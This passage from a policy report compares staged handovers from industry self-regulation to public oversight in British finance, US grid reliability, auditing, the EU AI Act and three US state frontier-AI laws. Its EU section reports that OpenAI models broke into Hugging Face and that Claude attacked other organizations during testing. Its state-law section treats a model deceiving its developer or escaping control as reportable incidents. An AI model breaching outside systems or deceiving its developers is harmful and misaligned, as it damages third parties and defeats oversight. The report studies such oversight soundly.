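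The 1995 collapse of Barings bank, after its trader Nick Leeson lost more than £800 million in Singapore, often appears on the same list. It is weaker evidence against self-regulation because a public body, the Bank of England, supervised Barings.

In February 1993 members of Parliament proposed two remedies. Alistair Darling, then a Labour opposition MP, wanted a complete overhaul in which most supervisors would represent the public interest (*Failure Of Self-Regulation Of Financial Services*, Darling 1993). Colvin (1993), in *Self Regulation Of Financial Services*, endorsed self-regulation and proposed restoring confidence with a new SRO, the Personal Investment Authority, which would handle complaints and compensation.

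The Conservative government tried Colvin's remedy. It kept self-regulation, and the new SRO opened in 1994. By May 1997 about 600,000 people had bought pensions on bad advice and only 7,000 of them had received compensation, according to Gordon Brown, the new Labour chancellor, in Hansard (1997).

On 20 May 1997, less than three weeks after Labour won the general election, Brown told Parliament that a "fully statutory system" would replace self-regulation. The SIB would absorb the SROs' work and take over banking supervision from the Bank of England. Brown argued that the two tiers confused investors and left nobody clearly responsible. Banks, insurers and securities firms were also merging, so one bank could have five regulators. Kenneth Clarke, Brown's predecessor, objected that regulating banks, insurers and investment firms took different skills, and that Brown was throwing the system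 into turmoil without publishing any details.

Ministers played down the link to the scandals and emphasized lower costs and greater efficiency, as The Independent reported at the time. This was probably good politics, since lower costs could appeal even to firms that didn't want a stricter regulator.

### A staged handover, 1997 to 2001

Brown's plan is a useful worked example of a staged handover because the people, the work and the legal powers moved at different times.

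| Date | What changed | Who held the legal power afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 May 1997 | Brown announced the plan | The SIB, the SROs and the existing public supervisors |
| October 1997 | The SIB became the Financial Services Authority (FSA) | The same bodies as before |
| During 1998 | The SROs' staff became FSA employees | The SROs, which paid the FSA to do their work |
| 1 June 1998 | The FSA took over banking supervision from the Bank of England | The FSA |
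| 1 January 1999 | The Treasury's insurance supervisors moved to the FSA | The Treasury, which contracted the work out |
| 1 May 2000 | The FSA took over the approval of stock market listings from the London Stock Exchange | The FSA |
| 14 June 2000 | The Financial Services and Markets Act became law | The SROs still regulated their members |
| 1 December 2001 | The act took effect, and the FSA could authorize, inspect and fine investment firms under its own rules | The FSA, and the SROs lost their role |

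Moving the staff in 1998 was the cleverest step. If an investment firm broke the rules in 1999, FSA employees investigated it, but an SRO still had the legal power to fine it. For about three years, a firm with a complaint might have wondered which of the two was responsible. But the FSA could train its staff and combine its systems before it had to use its new powers.

Moving the staff early also made the handover hard to reverse. The SROs still had boards, rulebooks and legal authority, but no staff of their own. If the bill had failed, they would have had to rehire people or keep paying the FSA. An industry body usually becomes entrenched because the public authority cannot do the work, but here the government had made the SROs dependent on the FSA's staff before Parliament had voted on the main bill.

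The FSA could take on so many people partly because it was legally the same company as the SIB. Darling, by then a Treasury minister, told Parliament that the SIB had simply adopted the new name, according to Hansard. The FSA charged fees to the firms it regulated and did not have to follow civil service pay scales. A statutory AI regulator could have the same structure, which would weaken the argument that only a private body can afford good testers, though the legislature would still have to be willing to let it pay them.

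The plan's main weakness was its timing. Brown gave no date for the final transfer and no fallback rule in case the legislation stalled. HM Treasury's *Renewed financial regulation for a renewed Britain* (1997) promised to replace old laws where possible instead of amending them, which gave a cleaner result but a very long bill. The Independent's *The Queen's Speech* reported that lawyers were alarmed by the FSA's "draconian powers", and the government agreed to have a committee of both houses examine the bill before it began its passage. The process took four and a half years, including more than seventeen months between the act becoming law and taking effect. A government with a small majority might have lost an election before finishing.

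### Why the two countries diverged

Scandal alone cannot explain the difference. Dealers in the second-largest American stock market had overcharged investors for years while their regulator failed to investigate. But an American investor might lose only about a hundred dollars on a trade, and the price gap went unnoticed until two economists found it. The British victims had lost part of their retirement income, and Brown reminded members of Parliament that they knew the victims' problems at first hand. Some British scandals also counted against a public regulator. After the banks Barings and BCCI collapsed, a parliamentary committee saw a strong case for taking supervision away from the Bank of England.

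Labour had wanted a handover since at least 1993, and its majority of 179 seats made such a large reform possible. The Conservatives had kept self-regulation even though they also had a majority for most of the decade after 1986. In Washington in 1996, a Democratic president faced a Republican Congress, so replacing the NASD would have needed support from both parties. But Congress had also left the NASD in place when it passed laws on securities regulation in 1964, 1975 and 1983.

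Cost has been an American argument for keeping self-regulators since 1938, when senators did not want to pay for a much bigger SEC. Britain avoided this problem by funding the FSA through fees. Congress sets the SEC's budget, so if the SEC took over FINRA's work, Congress would have to approve a larger budget even if firms reimbursed the full cost. This makes a handover harder to win support for, though Congress could remove the obstacle by letting the SEC keep the fees it collects from firms.

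British firms were more willing to accept change because they had many regulators, and a bank that answered to five of them could expect to save money by answering to one. American brokers that belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange had a milder version of the same problem, and there the result was a merger of two private bodies. Overlap is a good reason to have one regulator, but that regulator can be public or private.

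The incumbents' interests differed more sharply. Britain's SROs were at most nine years old in 1997, their boundaries had already changed, and their employees could expect jobs at the new regulator. The SIB might have led the resistance, but it took over the SROs' work instead. The NASD was almost sixty years old and owned a stock market, and the law required dealers to join it. The SEC also had little reason to want it replaced, because the NASD did much of the daily regulatory work at its members' expense.

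The most important difference was probably that Britain had a successor ready. The SIB already supervised the SROs and knew their rules, so it could absorb their staff within about a year of the announcement. The SEC had given up its small equivalent in 1983. Two countries are too few to prove this, and the SIB might have achieved nothing without Labour's majority. Still, a legislature that wants the option of replacing an industry body later should keep some public employees doing the same work from the start. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, their presence makes the industry body stricter, which suggests they would be worth paying for even if the handover never came.

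### The FSA in the 2008 crisis

Less than six years after the handover was complete, the new regulator failed badly. In September 2007 customers of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on short-term borrowing, queued to withdraw their savings. The FSA's own review, published the following March, found that its supervisors had not pressed the bank hard enough about the weaknesses in its business, that the people responsible for the bank had changed too often, and that senior managers had not overseen them closely enough. In October 2008 the government, with Alistair Darling as chancellor, had to rescue much larger banks, including Royal Bank of Scotland.

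The FSA could write rules, inspect banks, fine them and stop them from doing business, so it did not fail for lack of formal powers. It had used those powers gently, at a time when ministers praised light regulation and wanted international banks to come to London. A handover gives a new regulator the authority to be strict, but the regulator also needs the will to use it and enough experienced staff.

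American regulators did no better. From 2004, the SEC supervised the largest investment banks under a voluntary program. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the program in September 2008, after Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed, and conceded that "voluntary regulation does not work". Both the SEC and FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, the largest known Ponzi scheme. The crisis is therefore weak evidence about whether public or private regulators do the job better.

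The FSA did prove easier to remove than the NASD. Parliament abolished it in April 2013 and divided its work between two new regulators. One of them belonged to the Bank of England, which regained the bank supervision it had lost fifteen years earlier.

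## How voluntary rules became law in electricity and auditing

Britain's FSA had more than four years to prepare its own rulebook. A legislature that acts just after a disaster has much less time, and the only detailed rules available are usually the industry's. People who favor starting with voluntary rules for AI see this as an advantage, because a law can take effect quickly if companies have already written and tried the rules. Skeptics reply that the regulator will inherit whatever rules the industry chose to write and may never replace them.

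In the 2000s the United States twice turned an industry's voluntary rules into law. For the electricity grid, Congress kept the industry body and gave its rules legal force. In auditing, Congress moved authority from the profession to a new regulator, which kept the profession's rules.

### Thirty-five years of voluntary grid rules

In November 1965 a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States. Congress considered a law on grid reliability but did not pass one. In 1968 the utilities set up their own body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC wrote rules for running the high-voltage grid, such as how quickly an operator must return the system to a safe state after losing a line. It could not fine companies that broke the rules, so it relied on peer pressure.

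Peer pressure probably worked best while most utilities were local monopolies and lost little by helping each other. In the 1990s federal regulators opened the wholesale market to competition, so obeying a rule could mean turning down a profitable sale. After two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, NERC itself began asking for a law that would make its rules binding. AI companies have competed from the start, so they have never had the conditions that helped NERC's voluntary rules work.

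On 14 August 2003 the alarm software failed in the Ohio control room of FirstEnergy, an electric utility, and the operators did not notice. Within an hour and a half, three of the utility's high-voltage lines had sagged into trees that it had not trimmed. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) lists seven violations of NERC's rules, four of them by FirstEnergy. Among other things, the company failed to return its system to a safe state after losing the first line and to properly warn its neighbors. The other three violations involved the organizations that coordinate the grid across the region. The task force concluded that the blackout was preventable. Its first recommendation was that the U.S. and Canadian governments make compliance mandatory, with substantial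 penalties. It also found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004), and wanted NERC's funding to be independent of the companies it oversees.

These findings support building on an industry body's work, because NERC's rules already covered much of what went wrong and mainly lacked a means of enforcement.

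### Eighty-three standards out of 107

The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organization to write and enforce reliability standards under FERC's supervision. FERC chose NERC in July 2006 (FMLink, *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards*, 2007). NERC submitted 107 standards, most of which came from its voluntary rules.

FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), an order issued that March, approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had proposed. FERC held back the other 24 because it could not fully evaluate them until regional organizations wrote standards of their own, according to ACHR News' *Regulators Propose to Approve 83 Electric Reliability Standards* (2006). It expected companies to keep following those 24 voluntarily. FERC also ordered significant improvements to 56 of the 83.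 The remaining 27 approved standards, about a quarter of NERC's proposal, became law without such an order.

The approved standards became enforceable in June 2007, less than two years after the act, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. FERC probably could not have written 83 technical standards from scratch in that time. It reviewed the industry's standards closely before making them binding and told NERC what was wrong with them, but it made the 56 flawed standards binding before they were fixed and depended on NERC to fix them.

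### What FERC can do with a standard it dislikes

No standard is binding until FERC approves it, and FERC can enforce an approved standard itself if NERC does not. It can send a proposal back to NERC, in whole or in part, with its reasons. It can also order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, the power Thomas would give his AI agency. But FERC cannot write a standard or edit NERC's text, though the SEC can do both with FINRA's rules. The act also requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.

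Suppose NERC proposes that utilities keep trees three meters away from a certain kind of power line, and FERC thinks five meters is necessary. FERC can reject the proposal and order a new one by September. If NERC comes back with three and a half meters, FERC can reject that too, but it can never write the five-meter requirement into the standard itself. Until FERC approves a new standard, the old one stays in force, or if the subject is new, there is no standard.

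Companies in the industry vote on NERC's standards, and they voted down a change that FERC had ordered. In March 2010 FERC told NERC to amend its procedures so that a vote could no longer block compliance with a FERC order.

The procedure can be fairly quick when FERC has a clear idea of the standard it wants. In April 2013 gunmen damaged a substation near San Jose, California. FERC did not order a physical security standard until March 2014, but it then gave NERC only 90 days to submit one. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November. Eight months from order to approval is quick for electricity, but a frontier AI company might release two or three models in that time.

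Google cites NERC as a precedent for its proposed AI body. The NERC model depends on a supervising agency that knows the subject well enough to find fault with proposed standards, as NERC's supervisor did with 56 of them. An agency as small as CAISI would have trouble doing the same for AI.

### The Public Oversight Board closes itself

Auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of investors. Before 2002, the profession's association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), wrote the auditing standards, and the large firms reviewed each other's quality controls every three years. A Public Oversight Board, created in 1977 when members of Congress were threatening to regulate auditors, monitored these reviews. According to the trade publication CFO, the board had five members from outside accounting, and the AICPA funded its $5.2 million operation.

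The board could criticize a firm but not punish it. Its funding was also less secure than it looked. The SEC had requested a special review of whether auditors owned shares in companies their firms audited, but in 2000 the profession cut off money for it. Nguyen and colleagues see the same danger in letting AI companies fund their own overseer.

Enron, an energy company that had hidden enormous debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Weeks later its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed its latest review, conducted by a rival firm, Deloitte.

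On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, outlined a plan for a new private body with a majority of public members. The congressional watchdog GAO (2002) notes that the SEC had evidently developed the plan with the AICPA and the five largest accounting firms, and that the Public Oversight Board complained that nobody had consulted it. Three days later the board voted unanimously to close, although Congress had not yet created a successor. Its chairman, Bowsher (2002), told Pitt that the members felt they had "no other recourse". The Public Oversight Board's *Annual Report* (2002) calls the decision a matter of principle, after 25 years of representing the public interest.

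In June a second company, WorldCom, admitted to billions of dollars in false accounting, and on 30 July the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the GAO says has broad powers to inspect audit firms, set standards and impose sanctions. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, but its powers come from the statute. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its budget and rules.

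### Temporary standards without a deadline

The PCAOB needed standards before it had the staff to write any. In April 2003 it adopted the AICPA's standards on an "initial, transitional basis" (PCAOB, 2003). In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of Interim Auditing Standards*, one board member described them as "written in disappearing ink". The rules that adopted them carried a "T" for "temporary". The board would review each standard and decide whether to keep, change or repeal it.

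This was a reasonable way to begin, because the board was only a few months old and companies still needed audits. But the board set no date for finishing the review, and the old standards would stay in force if it did nothing. A schedule of ten standards a year would have covered all 49 by 2008.

The board did not own the text of its rules. It needed the AICPA's consent to put them on its website, and it announced only in September 2004 that it would do so, according to the PCAOB's *Board to Publish Interim Standards on Web Site*. By then the rules had bound auditors for more than a year. The same problem could be worse for AI, because an industry body's most valuable tests will be ones that it keeps secret. A law that adopts those tests should also give the regulator the right to use and change them.

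Gary Gensler, who had advised Senator Paul Sarbanes on the act, became chairman of the SEC in 2021. In the SEC's *Opening Statement on Auditing Standards and Rules*, he said that 42 of the 49 interim standards were still in use when he arrived. He later said that the board had updated only five in nineteen years, which would leave 44. Ho (2024), in *SEC Chair Gensler Praises Current PCAOB Members, Criticizes Past Boards*, reported that the board had updated 18 more since 2022 and that 26 remained, which fits the figure of 44.

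After 21 years, the board had still not updated more than half of the temporary standards. In *Our Collective Work to Protect Investors*, Williams (2024), the board's chair at the time, complained that "interim is not meant to be permanent". One standard that the board did replace, on confirming a company's balances with outsiders such as its bank, had referred to fax machines. The PCAOB's *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024) also replaced a group of standards on auditors' general responsibilities.

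Gensler pointed out that the AICPA had updated many of its own standards for audits of private companies while the PCAOB left the 2003 versions unchanged. The regulator was therefore enforcing choices that the profession had since abandoned, even though the profession had not had to fight to keep them.

The board had promised to check the old standards, but for nearly two decades it left most of them alone. This is partly excusable, because the board had inspections to run and wrote new standards on subjects such as risk assessment. The PCAOB's *Interim Standards* also describes the concepts in many of the remaining standards as sound, so an old standard is not necessarily bad.

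### The audit board in 2025 and 2026

Progress on the interim standards depended heavily on who ran the SEC. In late 2021, under Gensler, the SEC replaced four of the board's five members, and the updates sped up. Companies and audit firms complained of too many new rules, introduced too fast.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. Existing auditing standards, including the profession's rules that the PCAOB had adopted temporarily, would have stayed in force until the SEC changed them. The provision was removed in the Senate.

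Williams left under pressure in July. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025 and penalties fell by half to around $17.6 million. The SEC then once again removed four of the board's five members, cut its budget and pay, and chose Demetrios Logothetis as the new chair, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Logothetis had been an auditor at EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects.

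In May 2026 the new leaders dropped nearly all of the pending projects (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects*, 2026). By August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). In June the board asked the public for the first time which standards it should work on (Ho, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*, 2026), and some of the shelved work has come back as a result. The board is again considering changes to the interim standards on illegal acts by clients, companies that may not survive, and fraud, which is the reason Congress created the board. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* shows that the staff is still developing a project plan for all three.

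A replacement standard can take years to come into force even after it is adopted. The PCAOB adopted a new standard on audit firms' quality control in May 2024, to take effect in December 2025, but then postponed it by a year (PCAOB, 2025). In September 2026 it eased some of the requirements, for example by letting firms keep their records for five years instead of seven. Until the new standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, firms follow the quality control standards of 2003.

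### Keeping the body or keeping the rules

| | Electricity | Auditing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened to the industry body | NERC stayed, under FERC | The AICPA lost its authority over audits of public companies |
| Review before the old rules became binding | FERC examined each standard | The board promised to do it later |
| Who can write a new rule | NERC, though FERC can order one | The PCAOB, with the SEC's approval |
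| What happened to the old rules | 83 of 107 became binding, 56 of them with orders to improve | All 49 became binding, and 26 still needed updating in 2024 |

The electricity industry has more power over its rules today than auditors have over theirs, since FERC cannot write a standard without NERC. Yet the old electricity rules got a more thorough review, probably because of timing. FERC examined NERC's standards while deciding whether to give them legal force, when the blackout was still recent. The PCAOB made the existing auditing standards binding first, and nothing then forced it to review them.

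NERC shows most of the signs of entrenchment. It shares the final say on rules, FERC relies on it for much of the day-to-day checking, and the law requires an organization of its kind. The act does not name NERC, so FERC could in theory certify a replacement, but no other organization applied in 2006. Congress chose this arrangement knowingly, and nobody had promised that NERC would hand over its work, so the remaining sign, a missed date, does not apply.

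The AICPA shows almost none of the signs of entrenchment. It has no say over the rules for public companies, and the PCAOB inspects more than 800 audits a year with its own staff. Only the overdue review counts against the handover. Yet most of the AICPA's old standards lasted for two decades, so people can miss entrenchment if they look for it only in the industry body and not in its rules.

### Would reform have come without a disaster?

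In auditing, oversight probably would not have become statutory without a major scandal. In 1978 Representative John Moss proposed a statutory body to oversee auditors, but his bill did not pass. In 2000 an expert panel recommended a stronger Public Oversight Board, which got a new charter the next year but stayed private. Even Enron's collapse may not have been enough. After the bankruptcy, SEC chairman Harvey Pitt proposed another private body, and in April 2002 the House passed a bill much milder than the eventual law. The Senate passed Senator Paul Sarbanes's stricter version, by 97 votes to 0, only after WorldCom admitted misstating its accounts.

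Electricity reform was much closer to passing, because the industry body wanted it. In 2000 the Senate passed a bill similar to what Congress enacted in 2005, but the House did not. Sponsors then put the reliability provisions into a large energy bill. In November 2003, three months after the blackout, that bill fell a few votes short in the Senate, largely because it would have protected the makers of a gasoline additive from lawsuits. The provisions passed in 2005 as part of another large energy bill, and might well have done so even without the blackout.

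AI is somewhere between electricity and auditing. Several large developers say they would accept binding rules, as NERC did, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release. Several federal proposals would override state laws, and many people oppose this for reasons that have little to do with testing. A safety provision with broad support could fail because of that dispute, even after a disaster, as the electricity reliability rules did because of a dispute over a gasoline additive.

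## Laws that move AI oversight to public authorities in stages

The European Union, three US states and South Korea have all passed AI laws without waiting for a disaster. Each law leaves much of the detail to companies at first and gives public authorities more power on later dates. Supporters of a voluntary start can cite these laws as evidence that a handover can begin with rules companies helped write. Skeptics can reply that legislators mostly required what companies were already doing. California's legislature came close to saying so in its findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), where it described safety frameworks as something the major developers had "already voluntarily established", though it added that some companies disclosed too little.

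### A code that stands in for a standard

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to document it and to have a policy for obeying copyright law. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

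These duties are short and general. Article 55 tells a company to reduce systemic risks, for example, but not how much risk may remain when it releases a model. A company can show in three ways that it has done enough:

1. It can follow a code of practice. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarizes Article 53 as letting providers "initially rely on codes of practice".
2. It can follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. This gives more protection than a code, because the Commission then has to presume that the company complies with every duty the standard covers.
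3. It can do neither and convince the Commission that it has found another adequate way.

The code is therefore a provisional standard, which WilmerHale's *Another EU AI Act Milestone* (2025) calls a "transitional compliance tool". Recital 117 of the act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, sets two conditions for replacing the code, neither of which has a deadline. A harmonised standard must be published, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, must judge that standard suitable.

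*Article 56* required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if there was no adequate code by 2 August. The code came out on 10 July, as Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board accepted it as adequate at the start of August.

The EU AI Act has a better fallback than most of the American proposals. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 would have applied in August 2025 with or without a code, so a company that stalled the negotiations would have faced the same duties with less guidance on how to meet them. The fallback is weak because the Commission "may" write common rules but does not have to, so it could have left companies and lawyers to work out the duties for themselves.

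### Who wrote the code, and who signed it

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. About a thousand people and organizations took part, including companies, academics and campaign groups. Model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that these workshops gave developers privileged access. During the drafting, large-scale discrimination moved from the list of risks that every company would have to assess to a list of further risks to consider. Companies had wanted a shorter list of required risks, but the drafters may have made the change for other reasons.

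The finished code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission describes the safety and security chapter as state-of-the-art practices for managing the risks of the most advanced models. The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But each company writes its own safety framework, defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. It must send the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

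Experts who did not work for the developers ran the drafting process, and it was public, but each company still sets the most important number in the system, the level of risk at which it must hold back a model. Unlike under the Seoul frameworks of 2024, the AI Office receives the documents and can question them.

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the act. Meta must still comply with the act and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. A company that refuses to join the American accord of September 2026 has no such duty.

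### Standards that arrive late

In 2025, *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, a guide on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, estimated that the standards for general-purpose models would arrive in August 2027 or later. European standards bodies missed the original April 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan or that controls part of a medical device.

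Because of that delay, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that the high-risk duties start some months after it confirmed that standards and other guidance were available, with two final dates in case it never did. The legislators kept only the final dates. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a Korean report on the change, gives these as December 2027 for most high-risk systems, sixteen months later than planned, and August 2028 for those inside regulated products, a year later than planned.

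The legislators were probably right to prefer dates, since a finding by the Commission could have come early, late or in the middle of a company's product cycle. But the duties still slipped because the technical work wasn't ready, even though a law already in force had fixed their start date. If the standards are late again, companies will ask for another postponement and will have a precedent to cite.

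For general-purpose models, the duties already apply, so a late standard only keeps the code in use for longer. Replacing the code with a standard would not obviously move authority toward the public. The experts who led the drafting of the code answered to a public office, whereas private bodies write harmonised standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the members of the standards committee working on AI came from companies or consultancies. The AI Office would still have to find a standard suitable, but if it lacked the staff to examine the text closely, the switch could give companies more influence over the rules than they have now.

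### What changed on 2 August 2026

For the first year, companies had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. These powers took effect without another vote or any certification that the AI Office was ready.

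The Commission soon had reason to use these powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked other organizations during tests. In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information about the breaches and whether they had affected any organization in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules' enforcement.

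On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The legal dispute is about when the Commission's authority over a model begins. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both sets of incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers therefore doubt the act covers them. But Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk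 assessment during internal research.

The lawyers' argument is good for a model that never leaves the laboratory, but weaker if the company later sells the model, or if the company already sells other models and runs tests that can reach the open internet. If the exemption covers these incidents, the Commission will have all four powers over models on the market but very little power at the stage when the worst known incidents of 2026 happened. Companies would then oversee that stage alone, regardless of the code's terms.

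### Three American state laws compared

California, New York and Illinois start from almost the same text. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on California's act, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

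| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the company writes | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same as in California |
| When the framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
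| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Who audits | Nobody | Nobody | A private auditor that the company hires each year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

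A company must also send each state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The White House accord gives officials no such access. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, and Wilson Sonsini notes that those in California can sue over retaliation.

Because the same few companies operate in all three states, the strictest version of each rule will often apply in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result "a de facto national compliance standard". Suppose a company's engineers conclude on the morning of Monday, 1 March 2027 that a reportable incident has occurred. The company must notify New York and Illinois by Thursday morning. California's deadline is 16 March, twelve days later.

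But many alarming events would not be reportable. The three acts define a critical safety incident almost identically. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The other qualifying incidents are a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. If a foreign government stole a frontier model and had not yet hurt anyone with it, the company would probably have nothing to report. The break-in at Hugging Face would qualify only if lawyers agreed that the models had deceived OpenAI and that this raised the risk of a catastrophe. The EU code is stricter and requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, within five days.

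The fines are also much smaller than in Europe. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue risks $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states, and up to $600 million in the EU.

### Enforcing a promise that the company can rewrite

All three states let the attorney general sue a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, for example by skipping a required test, or that makes a materially false statement about following the framework. This transfers real power to the states, since nobody could fine a company for breaking the promises it made at the White House in 2023.

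But no state official approves the framework. The company chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards, and may change any of them. It must publish and justify any material change within thirty days. The company in the earlier example finds on 20 May that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, raises its threshold on 25 May and releases the model on 1 June. Under SB 53, it could wait until 24 June to publish and explain the new threshold. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of release, which might alert outsiders, but its website could still show the old framework.

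Fines might even weaken the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that many companies had already written that they "may consider" pausing, and a lawyer who expects lawsuits will recommend more wording of that kind. However, companies now have to explain each weakening in public, which Zhu found they often failed to do. Legislators could keep this benefit and avoid most of the weakening by requiring thirty days' notice before a weaker framework takes effect.

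### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York might be able to impose such a notice period without a new statute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the department that regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can add reporting and publication requirements if it decides they will help safety and transparency. The act's examples include requiring companies to provide information after an incident and to send their frameworks to the office. The act does not expressly let the office set a safety threshold or reject a framework, so a company would probably challenge any rule that did either.

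The developers pay the office's costs, in shares that the department assesses, and Illinois has a similar arrangement. The developers cannot withhold the money to influence the office, as Nguyen and colleagues fear they could with an industry body. Both states also forbid large developers to develop or operate a frontier model there unless they file a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed, which would be small for a frontier developer.

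Illinois moves more slowly than New York but goes further. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or ninety days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see every unredacted document it reasonably needs, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes.

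The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act's framework requirements, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. This audit is similar to Google's procedural audit, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. The company then has thirty days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and must send the redacted copy to the state. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, the same gap Stan found in the White House accord.

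Private auditors will see a company's full records, but the act entitles state officials only to a redacted report. After five years, a few auditing firms could know a great deal about how frontier developers manage risk, while the state agency would know only what the companies had agreed to leave in. The agency would lack the access to do the audits itself, which is one sign of entrenchment. Illinois has also written private auditors into law, so removing them would take another act.

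### When federal rules can replace state ones

No one was responsible for deciding when regulation had replaced the 2023 White House commitments. Each of the three state laws fixes this problem by letting a named state office designate federal rules that a developer may follow instead of the state's. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rules no longer qualify.

In California and New York, the substitution covers only incident reports, and the federal requirement must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's. New York also requires a copy of each federal report at the same time as federal officials. The Illinois clause covers the whole act, but only if the federal rules require independent audits too. Designating rules that qualify is mandatory in Illinois ("shall") and optional in the other two states ("may").

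These clauses could make a voluntary federal scheme binding, because a state office can designate a federal "guidance document" as well as a law. Suppose the federal government publishes guidance asking for incident reports within 48 hours, and California designates it. A company that chooses the federal route and then takes a week to report has violated California law, even though the guidance carried no penalty. A company might therefore prefer to keep the state's fifteen-day deadline. Congress could also override the state laws, as several federal proposals would, without replacing them with anything equivalent.

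### South Korea's grace period

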